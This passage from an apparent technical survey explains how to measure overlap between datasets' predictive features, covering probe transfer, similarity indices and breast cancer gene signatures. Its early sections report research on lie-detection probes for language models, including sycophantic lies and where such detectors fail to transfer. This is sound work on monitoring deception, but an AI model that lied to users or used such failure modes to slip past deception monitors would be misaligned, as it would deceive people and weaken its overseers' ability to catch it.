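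Neither the ordinary probes nor the features chosen on SQuAD did consistently better on the other datasets. Both did well at telling whether an equation could be solved from the values given, but only at the later of the two layers tested. On questions asking the age of a named person, who was either a celebrity or invented, the probe did badly and a few of the features did fairly well. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The probes' scores on new datasets also varied a good deal with the random sample of SQuAD questions used to train them.

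For every dataset, Heindrich and colleagues could find a single autoencoder feature with over 80% accuracy if they searched with that dataset's own labels, but the search on SQuAD often missed these features. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, but someone still has to choose among them, and that choice depends on the source dataset. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

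In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on eight datasets with shifted test examples, such as translated sentences or altered names. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features often transferred worse than logistic regression on the raw activations, and pruning features that looked irrelevant gave mixed results.

### Predicting the remaining length

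A probe can also predict a number. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to estimate how many tokens a model still had to write before the end of its answer. This is regression, not classification, so there is no AUROC. They measured the average error in tokens, and a transfer succeeded if the error was lower than that of always guessing the target dataset's median. Two of their datasets were synthetic: the model had to count up to a given number or down from it. The other five were natural text, with answers to maths problems, exam questions and trivia. Over three models, the successes were:

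| Trained on | Tested on natural text | Tested on synthetic data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 19 of 26 | 10 of 18 | 29 of 44 |
| Synthetic data | 0 of 22 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 28 |

The baseline is hard to beat in one respect, because the constant it predicts comes from the target data. A probe that tracked the length correctly but was always 200 tokens too high would do worse than the baseline. A probe can also beat the baseline and still predict poorly. Llama's probe for counting up had an error of 99 tokens on counting down, which beats the baseline's 118, but a probe trained on counting down had an error of 4.

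Merzouk and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, an explanation that resembles the colour and shape example. In a counting task, one feature of the prompt fixes the length of the answer, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that feature, even if the direction doesn't predict length elsewhere. Natural text has no such feature, and a direction that works for many kinds of prompt also tends to work for counting. The synthetic sets were also small, with 301 training prompts each, but their size cannot fully explain why the probes failed. One natural dataset had only 800 training prompts, and for Llama the researchers discarded over a third of those because the answers were too long. The probe trained on the rest still succeeded on three of its four targets.

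A reversed feature may also be involved. A larger last number means that more text remains when a model counts down, but less when it counts up. A probe that relied on that number would make reversed predictions on the other task. Llama's probe for counting down did have an error of 184 tokens on counting up, much worse than the baseline's 118.

### Probes that transferred well

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a large 2024 comparison of methods. It trained about 1,500 probes by combining eight ways of fitting a probe with 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. It scored each probe by recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on a target dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes from layer 13 of 40 upwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%. Probes at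 layer 9 or below did poorly, which fits the findings of Poulis and colleagues.

Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look good. If the best probe trained on a two-answer dataset is right 62.5% of the time, guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy. Readers raised a version of this objection, and the author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the report. For most datasets, the test also compared a true and a false answer to the same question. This is easier than ranking answers to different questions, because the question's effect on the score cancels out. Neither point would explain away an average of 92.8%, but together they make that average hard to compare with an AUROC from the deception tests.

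Other good results depend on how similar the datasets were. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one kind of fact detected lies about other kinds with a perfect AUROC in all six directions. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The results in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) are harder to explain by similarity. The paper's probes, trained on simple factual statements, generally did better on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself, so the target-referenced drop was negative.

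How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of falsehood. On Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other kind, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the user's expectation. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, an unsurprising reversal given that its training data labels true statements as lies.

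Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one of them. A single direction can therefore work for all these domains, though training on only one domain does not find it. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions to tell whether a model had answered correctly. The probes transferred well only between similar sets, such as different collections of general-knowledge questions, and training on six of the sets did not produce a good probe for the seventh. This is compatible with the result of Ying and colleagues, whose joint probe was tested only on domains included in its training data. Varied training data helps with the kinds of falsehood it includes but may not help with new ones.

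*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers should match probes to the deception they expect. In its tests, a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after testing improved it by 0.108.

Model size may explain some of the gap between the 70B results and those for small models. A commenter on the 2024 comparison reported that truth probes transferred better in larger versions of Llama-2. But size does not guarantee transfer, as the sycophancy results on the 70B model show. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. When the types of lie were absent from the detectors' training data, access to more of the model's layers did not always help, although making the probe larger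 did.

The same pair of datasets can also give different results in different models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors trained on one dataset on another and found that they transferred reasonably well for Llama models. For Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. Further training of a single model can also change the results. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A probe's features are functions of the model's activations, so changing the model changes which features the two datasets share.

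## How can the overlap between two datasets' predictive features be measured?

Few of the experiments described so far included a list of the features that predict the label in each dataset. Drawing up two such lists and comparing them takes five steps:

1. Describe both datasets with the same set of candidate features.
2. Score how well each feature predicts the label in each dataset.
3. Choose a cut-off, or rank the features by their scores.
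4. Compare the two sets, rankings or columns of scores.
5. Check the result against the overlap that chance would produce, and against the overlap between two samples of a single dataset.

### A shared set of features

Two datasets can record much the same thing under different names, so someone has to decide which features match before measuring their overlap. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranked the features used by network attack detectors on four datasets, but could not correlate the rankings because no two datasets shared more than two conventional feature names. For example, one dataset has a column for the total length of forward packets, while another has a column for bytes from the source.

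Images, unlike tables, don't come with ready-made features to compare, so researchers must compute them. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) used the same handcrafted measurements, such as texture and shape, to describe six sets of heart ultrasound images. Classifiers could readily identify which dataset an image came from using these measurements. This shows that the inputs differ, but researchers also need labels to determine whether the predictive features differ.

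### Scores for data and scores for models

Usefulness (the average of label times feature value), the chi-square statistic and mutual information all describe the data. The chi-square statistic and mutual information can detect relationships that usefulness misses, but they have no sign, so they cannot show that a feature's relationship with the label is reversed between datasets. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) uses the standard names "filters" for methods that score features from the data alone and "wrappers" for methods that use the error of a particular classifier.

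Other scores describe a trained model. The simplest is the weight that a linear model gives a feature. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one feature's values among the examples, as Shah and colleagues did with the vehicles in their digit pictures. A third score, the Shapley value, divides a single prediction among the features. Reveal an example's features to the model one at a time, in some order, and record how much the output changes on revealing feature j. The Shapley value of j is the average change over all possible orders. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in slightly different notation is

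φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's average output given only the features in S. For a linear model, the Shapley value reduces to w_j · (x_j − mean of x_j), where w_j is the feature's weight. Researchers usually rank features by their average absolute Shapley value over a dataset.

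These scores can differ a good deal. In dataset A of the colour and shape example, colour matches the label 95% of the time and shape 80% of the time. With each feature coded +1 and −1, the A-trained classifier gives:

| Score, measured on A | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Model weight | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Permutation importance (accuracy lost) | 45 points | 0 points |
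| Share of Shapley attribution | 68% | 32% |

Shape is a predictive feature of A, but it has no permutation importance because it never changes a decision, so a list of A's predictive features based on permutation importance would omit it. Scores computed from the data are therefore better for measuring the overlap between two datasets than scores computed from a model. Model scores are useful later, for working out which of the unshared features matter to a given classifier.

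Computing a model's attribution scores on the target dataset does not remove the problem. The A-trained classifier still gives colour 68% of the attribution in dataset B, where colour is random, because Shapley values depend on the model's output and not on the labels. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared attributions for attack detectors within and across datasets. Two of the three most influential features were the same in both settings, but their order and importance differed, and the network protocol became important only across datasets. The paper suggests that this is because the mix of protocols differs between datasets. If so, the change reflects the inputs and does not show whether the protocol predicts attacks in the target.

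Shapley values also depend on the data used to compute the averages. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), changing the surrounding dataset turned one feature's Shapley value for the same data point from positive to negative.

The choice of model also affects the measured overlap. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. Disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Comparing a tree trained on A with a linear model trained on B would mix this disagreement with any difference between the datasets.

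Even retraining the same type of model can change a feature ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on one breast cancer dataset and compared pairs of nearly interchangeable measurements, such as a tumour's largest perimeter and largest area. The two features in a pair swapped order between models 28% to 48% of the time. Averaging over several retrained models reduces this noise. The type of score matters less when one feature is dominant. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), the same feature ranked first by chi-square, logistic regression weight and random forest importance.

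### Choosing a cut-off

A threshold has to allow for chance. With n examples, the measured usefulness of a feature that is really useless varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 400 examples this is 0.05, so about 45 of 1,000 useless candidates will pass a threshold of 0.1. More will pass with a smaller dataset, and the ones that pass will rarely be the same in both datasets.

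The alternative is to take the k highest-scoring features from each dataset. This keeps the lists equally long, but it includes useless features if fewer than k predict the label and omits useful ones if more than k do. Any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so it makes sense to try several. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares similarly accurate models trained on one dataset, reports the overlap of the models' top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

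### Jaccard index and containment

Let A and B now stand for the two predictive feature sets, and |A| for the number of features in A. The Jaccard index is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment divides by the size of one set instead:

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The table compares two cases. In the first, A has 10 predictive features and B has 4, all of which are among A's 10. In the second, A and B have 7 each and share 4.

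| Measure | A has 10, B has 4, 4 shared | A has 7, B has 7, 4 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Containment of A in B | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Containment of B in A | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Swapping A and B changes neither the intersection nor the union, so the Jaccard index is the same in both directions and, unlike the two containments, cannot represent asymmetric transfer. In the first case, all of B's features also work in A, but six of A's features do not work in B.

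The two containments also correspond roughly to the two ways of measuring a drop. For transfer from A to B, low containment of A in B means many features are useful only in the source, which increases the source-referenced drop. Low containment of B in A means many features are useful only in the target, which increases the target-referenced drop.

If both lists have k features, the two containments are equal for any pair of datasets. A researcher who wants to detect asymmetry with containment should therefore select features by a threshold rather than take a fixed number.

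*Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) reviews several related indices. One is Ochiai's index, the geometric mean of the two containments, which is 0.63 for the sets of 10 and 4. Ochiai's index and most of the others are symmetric because they usually serve to compare lists from repeated samples of one dataset, where neither list is the source or the target.

### Rankings and signs

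Jaccard and containment ignore the order of the features. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced for lists such as search results, gives more weight to the top and works even when the lists have only some members in common. At each depth d, take the share of features that the two top-d lists have in common, and call it O_d. Then

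RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · O_d

where the sum runs over all depths and p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. With p = 0.9, two rankings that differ only in the order of their first two features score 0.90. If they differ only in the order of the ninth and tenth, they score 0.995. The measure is symmetric, and it does not register how far apart the scores are or whether a feature's sign has reversed.

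To take account of signs, compare the scores themselves. If u_f is the usefulness of feature f in A and v_f its usefulness in B, one measure is the cosine similarity

Σ u_f v_f / √(Σ u_f² · Σ v_f²)

which runs from −1 to 1. An ordinary correlation would first subtract the mean from each column of scores. The result would then depend on arbitrary coding decisions, such as whether a column records "red" or "blue" as the high value. Without the subtraction, a change of coding reverses the feature's score in both datasets and cancels out.

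Signs matter in the version of the colour and shape example where colour matches the label only 30% of the time in B. Colour and shape have usefulness 0.9 and 0.6 in A, and −0.4 and 0.6 in B. With a threshold of 0.3, both features are predictive in both datasets, so the Jaccard index and both containments are 1. Yet the A-trained classifier is right only 30% of the time on B. The cosine similarity is 0, because colour contributes −0.36 to the sum and shape +0.36. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't reflect the better transfer in the other direction, where the B-trained classifier is right 80% of the time on A.

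### Weighting by reliance

Containment counts every feature equally, although a classifier may rely heavily on some and hardly at all on others. A weighted version counts each feature by its share of the trained model's attribution. In the earlier example, where A has 10 predictive features and shares four with B, the containment of A in B is 0.4 however much the A-trained model relies on those four. If they carry 30% of the model's attribution, the other 70% rests on features that do not predict the label in B. If they carry 95%, only 5% rests on such features.

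Treating features with reversed signs as unshared restores the asymmetry that cosine similarity missed. In the example with reversed colour, colour receives 68% of the A-trained classifier's attribution but only 38% of the B-trained classifier's, which gives colour a weight of −0.85 and shape a weight of 1.39. These percentages don't estimate the drop, because colour outweighs shape in every decision the A-trained classifier makes and in none of the B-trained classifier's.

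*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) checked the main features of a decision tree in this way, after training it on the Edge-IIoTset dataset to detect attacks on industrial networks. Five of the 16 features accounted for 83% of the attribution. The most important, the absence of a destination port, was present in 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42% and 0.09% of the attack traffic in two other datasets. Calculating how useful the feature is in those datasets would also require its frequency in their harmless traffic. If it were common there, it would still be predictive, but of harmless traffic instead of attacks.

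Overlap can also mean that a single feature takes the same values in both datasets. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the Jaccard index to compare each feature's values in training and test data from a supply chain. The index was close to 0 for transaction numbers, which are nearly always new, and above 0.5 for features that identify products or organisations. The index alone could not explain which models lost the most reliability, because a model may barely use a feature whose values have changed. The share of attribution on the model's top feature matched the losses in reliability more closely.

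### Comparison with chance

Two lists can overlap without reflecting anything the datasets share. If each list contains k of n features, picked at random, each feature in the second list has a k/n chance of being in the first, so they share k²/n features on average. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts this from the observed number of shared features, r, and divides by the largest possible excess:

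(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Two lists of 10 from 100 features that share 4 have an index of (400 − 100)/(10 × 90) = 0.33. Random lists would share one feature on average, and they would share four or more less than 1% of the time. But if there were only 20 features, random lists would share five on average, and sharing four would give an index of −0.2. The Jaccard index is 0.25 in both cases. For random lists, it also rises with the length of the lists, as Kuncheva shows with random sequences of ten features. Two random lists of nine features out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.82.

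Kuncheva's formula requires lists of equal length. Nogueira and colleagues generalise it to any number of lists of any length, using how much each feature's selection varies from list to list. For two lists, their measure is

1 − u / (2n · q(1 − q))

where u is the number of features in only one of the lists and q is the average list length divided by n. For the sets of 10 and 4, chosen from 100 candidates, it is 0.54.

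Both indices are symmetric, but one can compare each containment with chance separately. The containment of A in B is 0.4, compared with an average of 4/100 for random lists, and the containment of B in A is 1, compared with 10/100. All four of B's features would fall among A's ten by chance about once in 19,000 times. This calculation assumes that each feature is equally likely to appear. If some candidates never vary, or several are near copies of one another, the effective number of candidates is smaller and chance overlap is more common.

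### Comparison with resamples

An overlap well above chance may still be lower than the overlap between two samples of the same dataset. Nogueira and colleagues describe the usual check, which is to draw many random samples with replacement from one dataset, list the predictive features found in each, and measure how similar the lists are. If lists from samples of A typically have a Jaccard index of 0.45 with one another, an index of 0.40 between A and B is little evidence that the datasets differ. The samples should match the size of the smaller dataset, because smaller samples give noisier lists.

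The baseline can be low, especially for attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) applies the Jaccard index and rank-biased overlap to repeated explanations within one dataset, and finds that the Jaccard index detects changes in the top few features. These two measures can supply the baseline for a comparison between datasets.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures a related kind of overlap, between circuits for variants of the same task. A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that matter most for a task. The strongest 5% of connections had average Jaccard indices of 0.30 to 0.66 across variants. To test whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another, the paper compared the shortfall with the variation that resampling alone produced.

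Exact matching can also count two nearly identical features as different. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares indices that account for similarity between features on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. These adjusted indices often differed strongly from the unadjusted one.

### Features learned by networks

Two networks trained separately have no common list of features, since the twelfth unit in one has no particular connection with the twelfth unit in the other. One solution is to run both datasets through a single pretrained network with fixed weights and measure how well each activation predicts the labels in each dataset. But this compares only the features that the pretrained network represents, and a network trained on either dataset might learn others.

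Individual activations tend to mix several features, so researchers often compare whole directions in activation space, such as those of two probes. Probes with similar directions can still perform differently on other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues trained answerability probes on different random samples of SQuAD and found that the probes had high cosine similarity, but their accuracy on other datasets varied considerably.

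Sparse autoencoders offer a second solution, because a single autoencoder provides the same large set of features for every dataset. The set is so large that two random lists of 25 features would rarely share even one, but longer lists can share many by chance.

*PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored each autoencoder feature by how closely its activation tracked the benefit of including worked examples in a prompt. For each of four datasets (news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotional dialogue), it kept the 512 features with the most positive scores and the 512 with the most negative. Any two datasets shared 87 to 207 of these features (Jaccard indices of 0.044 to 0.112), and the two review datasets shared the most. Judging by the feature numbers in the paper, the autoencoder probably has 16,384 features, so two random lists of this length would share about 64. Kuncheva's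 index, which corrects for this chance overlap, would then be only 0.02 to 0.15.

Of the features that appeared in exactly two lists, 44% had opposite signs in the two datasets, only slightly below the roughly 50% expected if the signs were random.

However, when Hao and colleagues used features from one dataset to choose worked examples for another, average accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 77.3% when the features came from the same dataset. This is limited evidence that the datasets share features, because the method discards the features' signs and also uses general similarity between texts. Without general similarity, randomly chosen features gave an accuracy only 1.3 points lower than the selected features.

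A third approach avoids listing features and tests whether layers trained on one dataset are useful for another. Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016), in *Neural Dataset Generality*, pictured each dataset as a region in a Venn diagram of visual patterns. A general dataset contains most of the patterns of a more specific one, but not the reverse. Since they could not measure the regions directly, they trained a network on dataset A, froze its early layers, and retrained the last k layers and the final classifier on dataset B. The generality of A with respect to B is

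g_k(A, B) = Ψ_k(B | A) / Ψ(B | random)

where Ψ_k(B | A) is the accuracy on B with the reused layers and Ψ(B | random) is the accuracy on B of a network trained there from a random start. A value of 1 or more means that the layers from A serve B at least as well as its own would. Swapping A and B generally changes the score.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was the most specific of the character datasets, since layers trained on any of the others worked well on it. The score also applies to classes within a dataset. Venkatesan and colleagues trained a network on the digits 4, 5 and 8, froze all its layers except the final classifier, and retrained that on a single example of each of the other seven digits. The retrained network reached 73% accuracy on those seven digits, compared with 56% for a network trained from scratch on the same seven examples.

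The score does not separate the variety of a dataset's features from the amount of data. Layers trained on English characters worked better for Kannada, an Indian script, than layers trained on Kannada itself. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that English characters are more general, noting that Kannada letters consist mostly of curves. But their Kannada dataset had only 5,694 training images, while the English ones had 9,300 and about 271,000. Training on equal numbers of images would show how much of the advantage comes from the characters.

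Dataset generality also corresponds to only one of the two containments, the containment of B in A. Reusing A's layers for B works well if A supplies the features that B needs, and retraining removes most of the harm from features that predict only in A. The dataset with 10 predictive features could therefore have a high generality score with respect to the one with 4, even if a classifier trained on the first did badly on the second without retraining.

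## When does low or high overlap mislead?

Two lists of predictive features can share almost no features even when the datasets behind them hardly differ. The best-documented case is in breast cancer. In the early 2000s, several research groups tried to use gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is in a tumour, to predict which breast tumours would spread to other organs within a few years of surgery. Each group published a signature, a list of genes whose activity predicted the outcome. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, noted that one group's 456 genes and another's 231 had only 17 in common. The 456-gene list shared only two genes with a third group's list.

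The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and different statistics, and any of these differences could have caused the low overlap. To rule these out, Ein-Dor and colleagues used a single dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. It had already yielded a well-known signature, made up of the 70 genes whose activity correlated most strongly with whether a patient stayed free of metastases for five years. They ranked the genes in the same way on 77 of the patients, then built classifiers from the next 70 genes, the 70 after those, and so on. Seven of these lower-ranked sets, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. They then tried 1,000 other divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of them, at least one lower-ranked set did at least as well as the top set, although 19 test patients are too few to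 reveal small differences in accuracy.

The top 70 genes also changed with the choice of patients. Any two groups of 77 drawn from the 96 share at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Drawing patients with replacement, to imitate independent groups, reduced the average to 12.2. Random lists would share about 0.8.

Ein-Dor and colleagues give three reasons why lists of top genes from different groups of patients can overlap little. Many genes correlate with survival (1,234 of 5,852, at a false discovery rate of about 10%), their correlations differ only slightly, and the correlations vary from one group of patients to another. With 77 patients, a gene's measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the top genes' correlations are only 0.3 to 0.5. A gene ranked around 1,000th therefore has a real chance of reaching the top 70 in another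 sample.

Larger samples reduce these fluctuations, but halving them takes four times as many patients. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy of a prognostic gene signature*, checked this on 1,372 patients pooled from eight datasets. Top-100 lists overlapped by an average of 1.33% when they came from random samples of 100 patients, and by 16.56% when they came from samples of 600. Kim regards this as good agreement with the estimate. But two samples of 600 from a pool of 1,372 have about 262 patients in common, so lists from samples with no shared patients would probably overlap less.

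Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed … for Prediction of Cancer Outcome?*, suspects that the 2006 model's estimate of the number of patients needed is too high. The model assumes that the genes' true correlations with survival are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the errors in measuring them are also independent. Jacobovic proves that these assumptions can conflict when the expression data are normally distributed. In a simulation that seriously violated these assumptions, the model's own check did not detect the violations, and the model overestimated the number of patients needed.

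The figures also suggest that samples drawn with replacement give too high a baseline for overlap. Such samples gave Ein-Dor and colleagues an overlap of 17% (12.2 of 70), far above the 1.33% that Kim found with slightly more patients. The two studies differ in other ways, but repeated draws from the same 96 patients also reproduce the same chance correlations, which makes the lists look more stable than they are. Splitting one dataset into two halves with no patients in common avoids this, as long as the comparison between datasets uses samples the same size as those halves.

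### Different genes, similar predictions

If many genes can substitute for one another, classifiers built on different lists should still agree about most patients. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, applied five published predictors to the same 295 patients. Four predicted relapse and survival, but the fifth, which used the ratio between two genes, did not. The 70-gene signature and a 21-gene test called the recurrence score put 81% of patients in the same outcome group. Since each classed more than 60% of patients as high-risk, they would have agreed on 53% even if their predictions had been unrelated. Among patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors, they agreed on 77%, compared with 50% by chance.

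Much of the agreement was on tumours of recognisably aggressive types. For example, both predictors gave a poor prognosis to all 53 "basal-like" tumours, and most disagreements were within two milder types. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* (Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues, 2008) compared nine signatures on seven datasets and found that they performed about equally well overall, but all nine agreed on only half of the tumours. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' result, because requiring all nine signatures to agree is a much stricter test than requiring two to agree.

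Kim measured agreement and overlap on the same pool of patients. With 100 training patients, the top-100 gene lists had almost nothing in common, yet pairs of classifiers agreed on 83% of test patients. With 300, they agreed on about 95%. The two measurements don't describe exactly the same lists, because the classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test, not just the top 100. Even with 500 training patients, the classifiers were wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If two classifiers agree on 96.5% of patients and each misclassifies about 35%, both must misclassify roughly the same third. Agreement is therefore evidence that two classifiers use the same information, but not that this information predicts the outcome well.

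### Shared pathways

Several studies looked for that common information in biological pathways, groups of genes that work together. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh, 2008) compared the 70-gene signature with a 512-gene signature based on wound healing. They shared only two genes, but both were enriched for the same 142 of 661 "modules", sets of genes that earlier experiments had linked to a common cause, such as a drug. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* (Yu, Sieuwerts and colleagues, 2007) drew many samples from one collection of patients and reported that the resulting lists contained different genes with similar functions.

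Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures … Capture the Same Biological Processes?*, dispute how much biology the lists share. Domany had worked on both earlier studies of unstable lists. They point out that Yu and colleagues tested each list against 304 processes at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, which could produce up to 15 false matches per list. They also argue that Shen and colleagues calculated their pathway p-values incorrectly. When a list contained k genes from a pathway, Shen and colleagues used the probability of drawing more than k by chance, instead of k or more. This hardly matters for long lists, but several of the reported matches rest on a single gene. For example, one pathway has 8 genes among the 11,342 on the chip, and one of them is among the signature's 50 annotated genes. The probability of drawing at least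 one by chance is 0.035, while the probability of drawing more than one is 0.0005.

Drier and Domany then compared the 70-gene signature with a 60-gene signature from another group. Without correction for multiple tests, 18 processes were enriched in both, more than in nearly all pairs of random lists (p = 0.015). Most of the 18 concerned cell division, and such categories are nested, so one common process can produce many matches. When they removed every gene whose activity closely followed a marker of cell proliferation, only one or two shared processes remained, no more than random lists would produce. They conclude that the two signatures demonstrably share only proliferation, which doctors already knew to be a sign of poor prognosis. The signatures could still share other processes that the test missed. Removing genes shortens lists that were already short, and Drier and Domany acknowledge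 that their test could fail to detect a process represented by a single gene.

A later comparison of 33 signatures fits their conclusion fairly well. *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures* (Huang, Murphy and Xu, 2018) found that 238 of 1,895 distinct genes appeared in more than one signature, as did 429 of 1,979 functional categories. Most of the shared categories concerned the cell cycle.

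Proliferation may also explain why the genes are so interchangeable. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) built an index of proliferation from healthy tissue and found that 58% of the genes measured in the tumours correlated with it. More than 90% of random lists of over 100 genes predicted survival at the 5% significance level. Of 47 published signatures, 28 did no better than random lists of the same length, and adjusting the data for the proliferation index removed most of the signatures' predictive value. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues counted a correlation in either direction as a success, whereas a real signature specifies which direction indicates higher risk. Counting both directions makes it easier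 for a random list to succeed, but the published signatures had the same advantage, and the result held in a second group of patients.

### Grouping correlated features

The same problem arises with any features that are close copies. Suppose two columns each match the label 80% of the time and agree with each other on 98% of examples. Replacing one with the other changes only 2% of predictions and leaves the accuracy at 80%. In a sample of 400 examples, the columns differ on about eight, and whichever is right on more of those eight scores higher. Two samples from the same population will therefore rank the columns differently about half the time.

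Suppose a dataset has ten such pairs, and a selection method keeps the better column from each. Lists from two samples will share five of their ten columns on average, and their Jaccard index will average about 0.35. An index of 0.35 between datasets A and B would therefore not indicate that they differ. If each pair were instead a set of 20 near-copies, the lists would share an average of only 0.5 columns, while still representing the same ten signals. Treating each set of copies as one feature raises the index to 1 in both cases.

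Comparing the index with the overlap between resamples prevents a false alarm, but it does not show what the lists have in common. Grouping correlated features before comparing the lists can show this. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* identified 524 genes with a reliable link to survival. Of these, 71% were strongly co-expressed with proliferation, 26% with the oestrogen receptor and 2% with ERBB2, a gene that some aggressive tumours overproduce. For comparing datasets, the 524 genes are therefore closer to three features than to 524 separate ones.

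The size of the groups affects how much two lists overlap. If "correlated" were defined loosely enough, the 58% of genes that follow proliferation would form a single group, and practically any two lists would overlap. The overlap after grouping therefore needs its own comparison with random lists, like the one Drier and Domany made for pathways.

Grouping features can also hide a real difference, because two features that are strongly correlated in one dataset may be only weakly correlated in another. If all the round objects in A are heavy and all the others are light, a classifier trained on A may use either shape or weight. If only shape predicts the label in B, the classifier will transfer only if it relies on shape. It is safer to group two features only if they are strongly correlated in both datasets.

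### Identical lists that fail to transfer

A high overlap can be just as misleading. Suppose that five features each match the label 80% of the time in A, independently of one another, and that an A-trained classifier takes a majority vote. In B, some of them are reversed and match the label only 20% of the time. All five are equally strong predictors in both datasets, so the two lists are identical:

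| Features reversed in B | Jaccard index | Cosine similarity | Accuracy of A-trained classifier on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 85% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 65% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | 35% |
| 4 | 1 | −0.6 | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | −1.0 | 6% |

Signed scores reveal such reversals but not differences in scale, because usefulness is defined on standardised features, but a trained classifier receives the numbers as recorded. *Can Survival Prediction Be Improved By Merging Gene Expression Data Sets?* (Yasrebi, Sperisen and colleagues, 2009) points out that different machines report the same gene's activity on different scales, and that some laboratories publish absolute values while others publish the logarithm of a ratio to a reference sample. If a gene's values centre on 8 in A and on 0 in B, a classifier with a cut-off at 8 will give nearly every patient in B the same label.

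Moving the cut-off corrects that error, but it does not correct errors that arise when features change scale relative to one another. Suppose two genes vary independently within each class, and each has normally distributed values with a mean of +1 in one class, −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds the two values is right 92% of the time. If B records one gene in units that make its values ten times as large, that gene dominates the sum and accuracy falls to 86%, although each gene still separates the classes as well as before.

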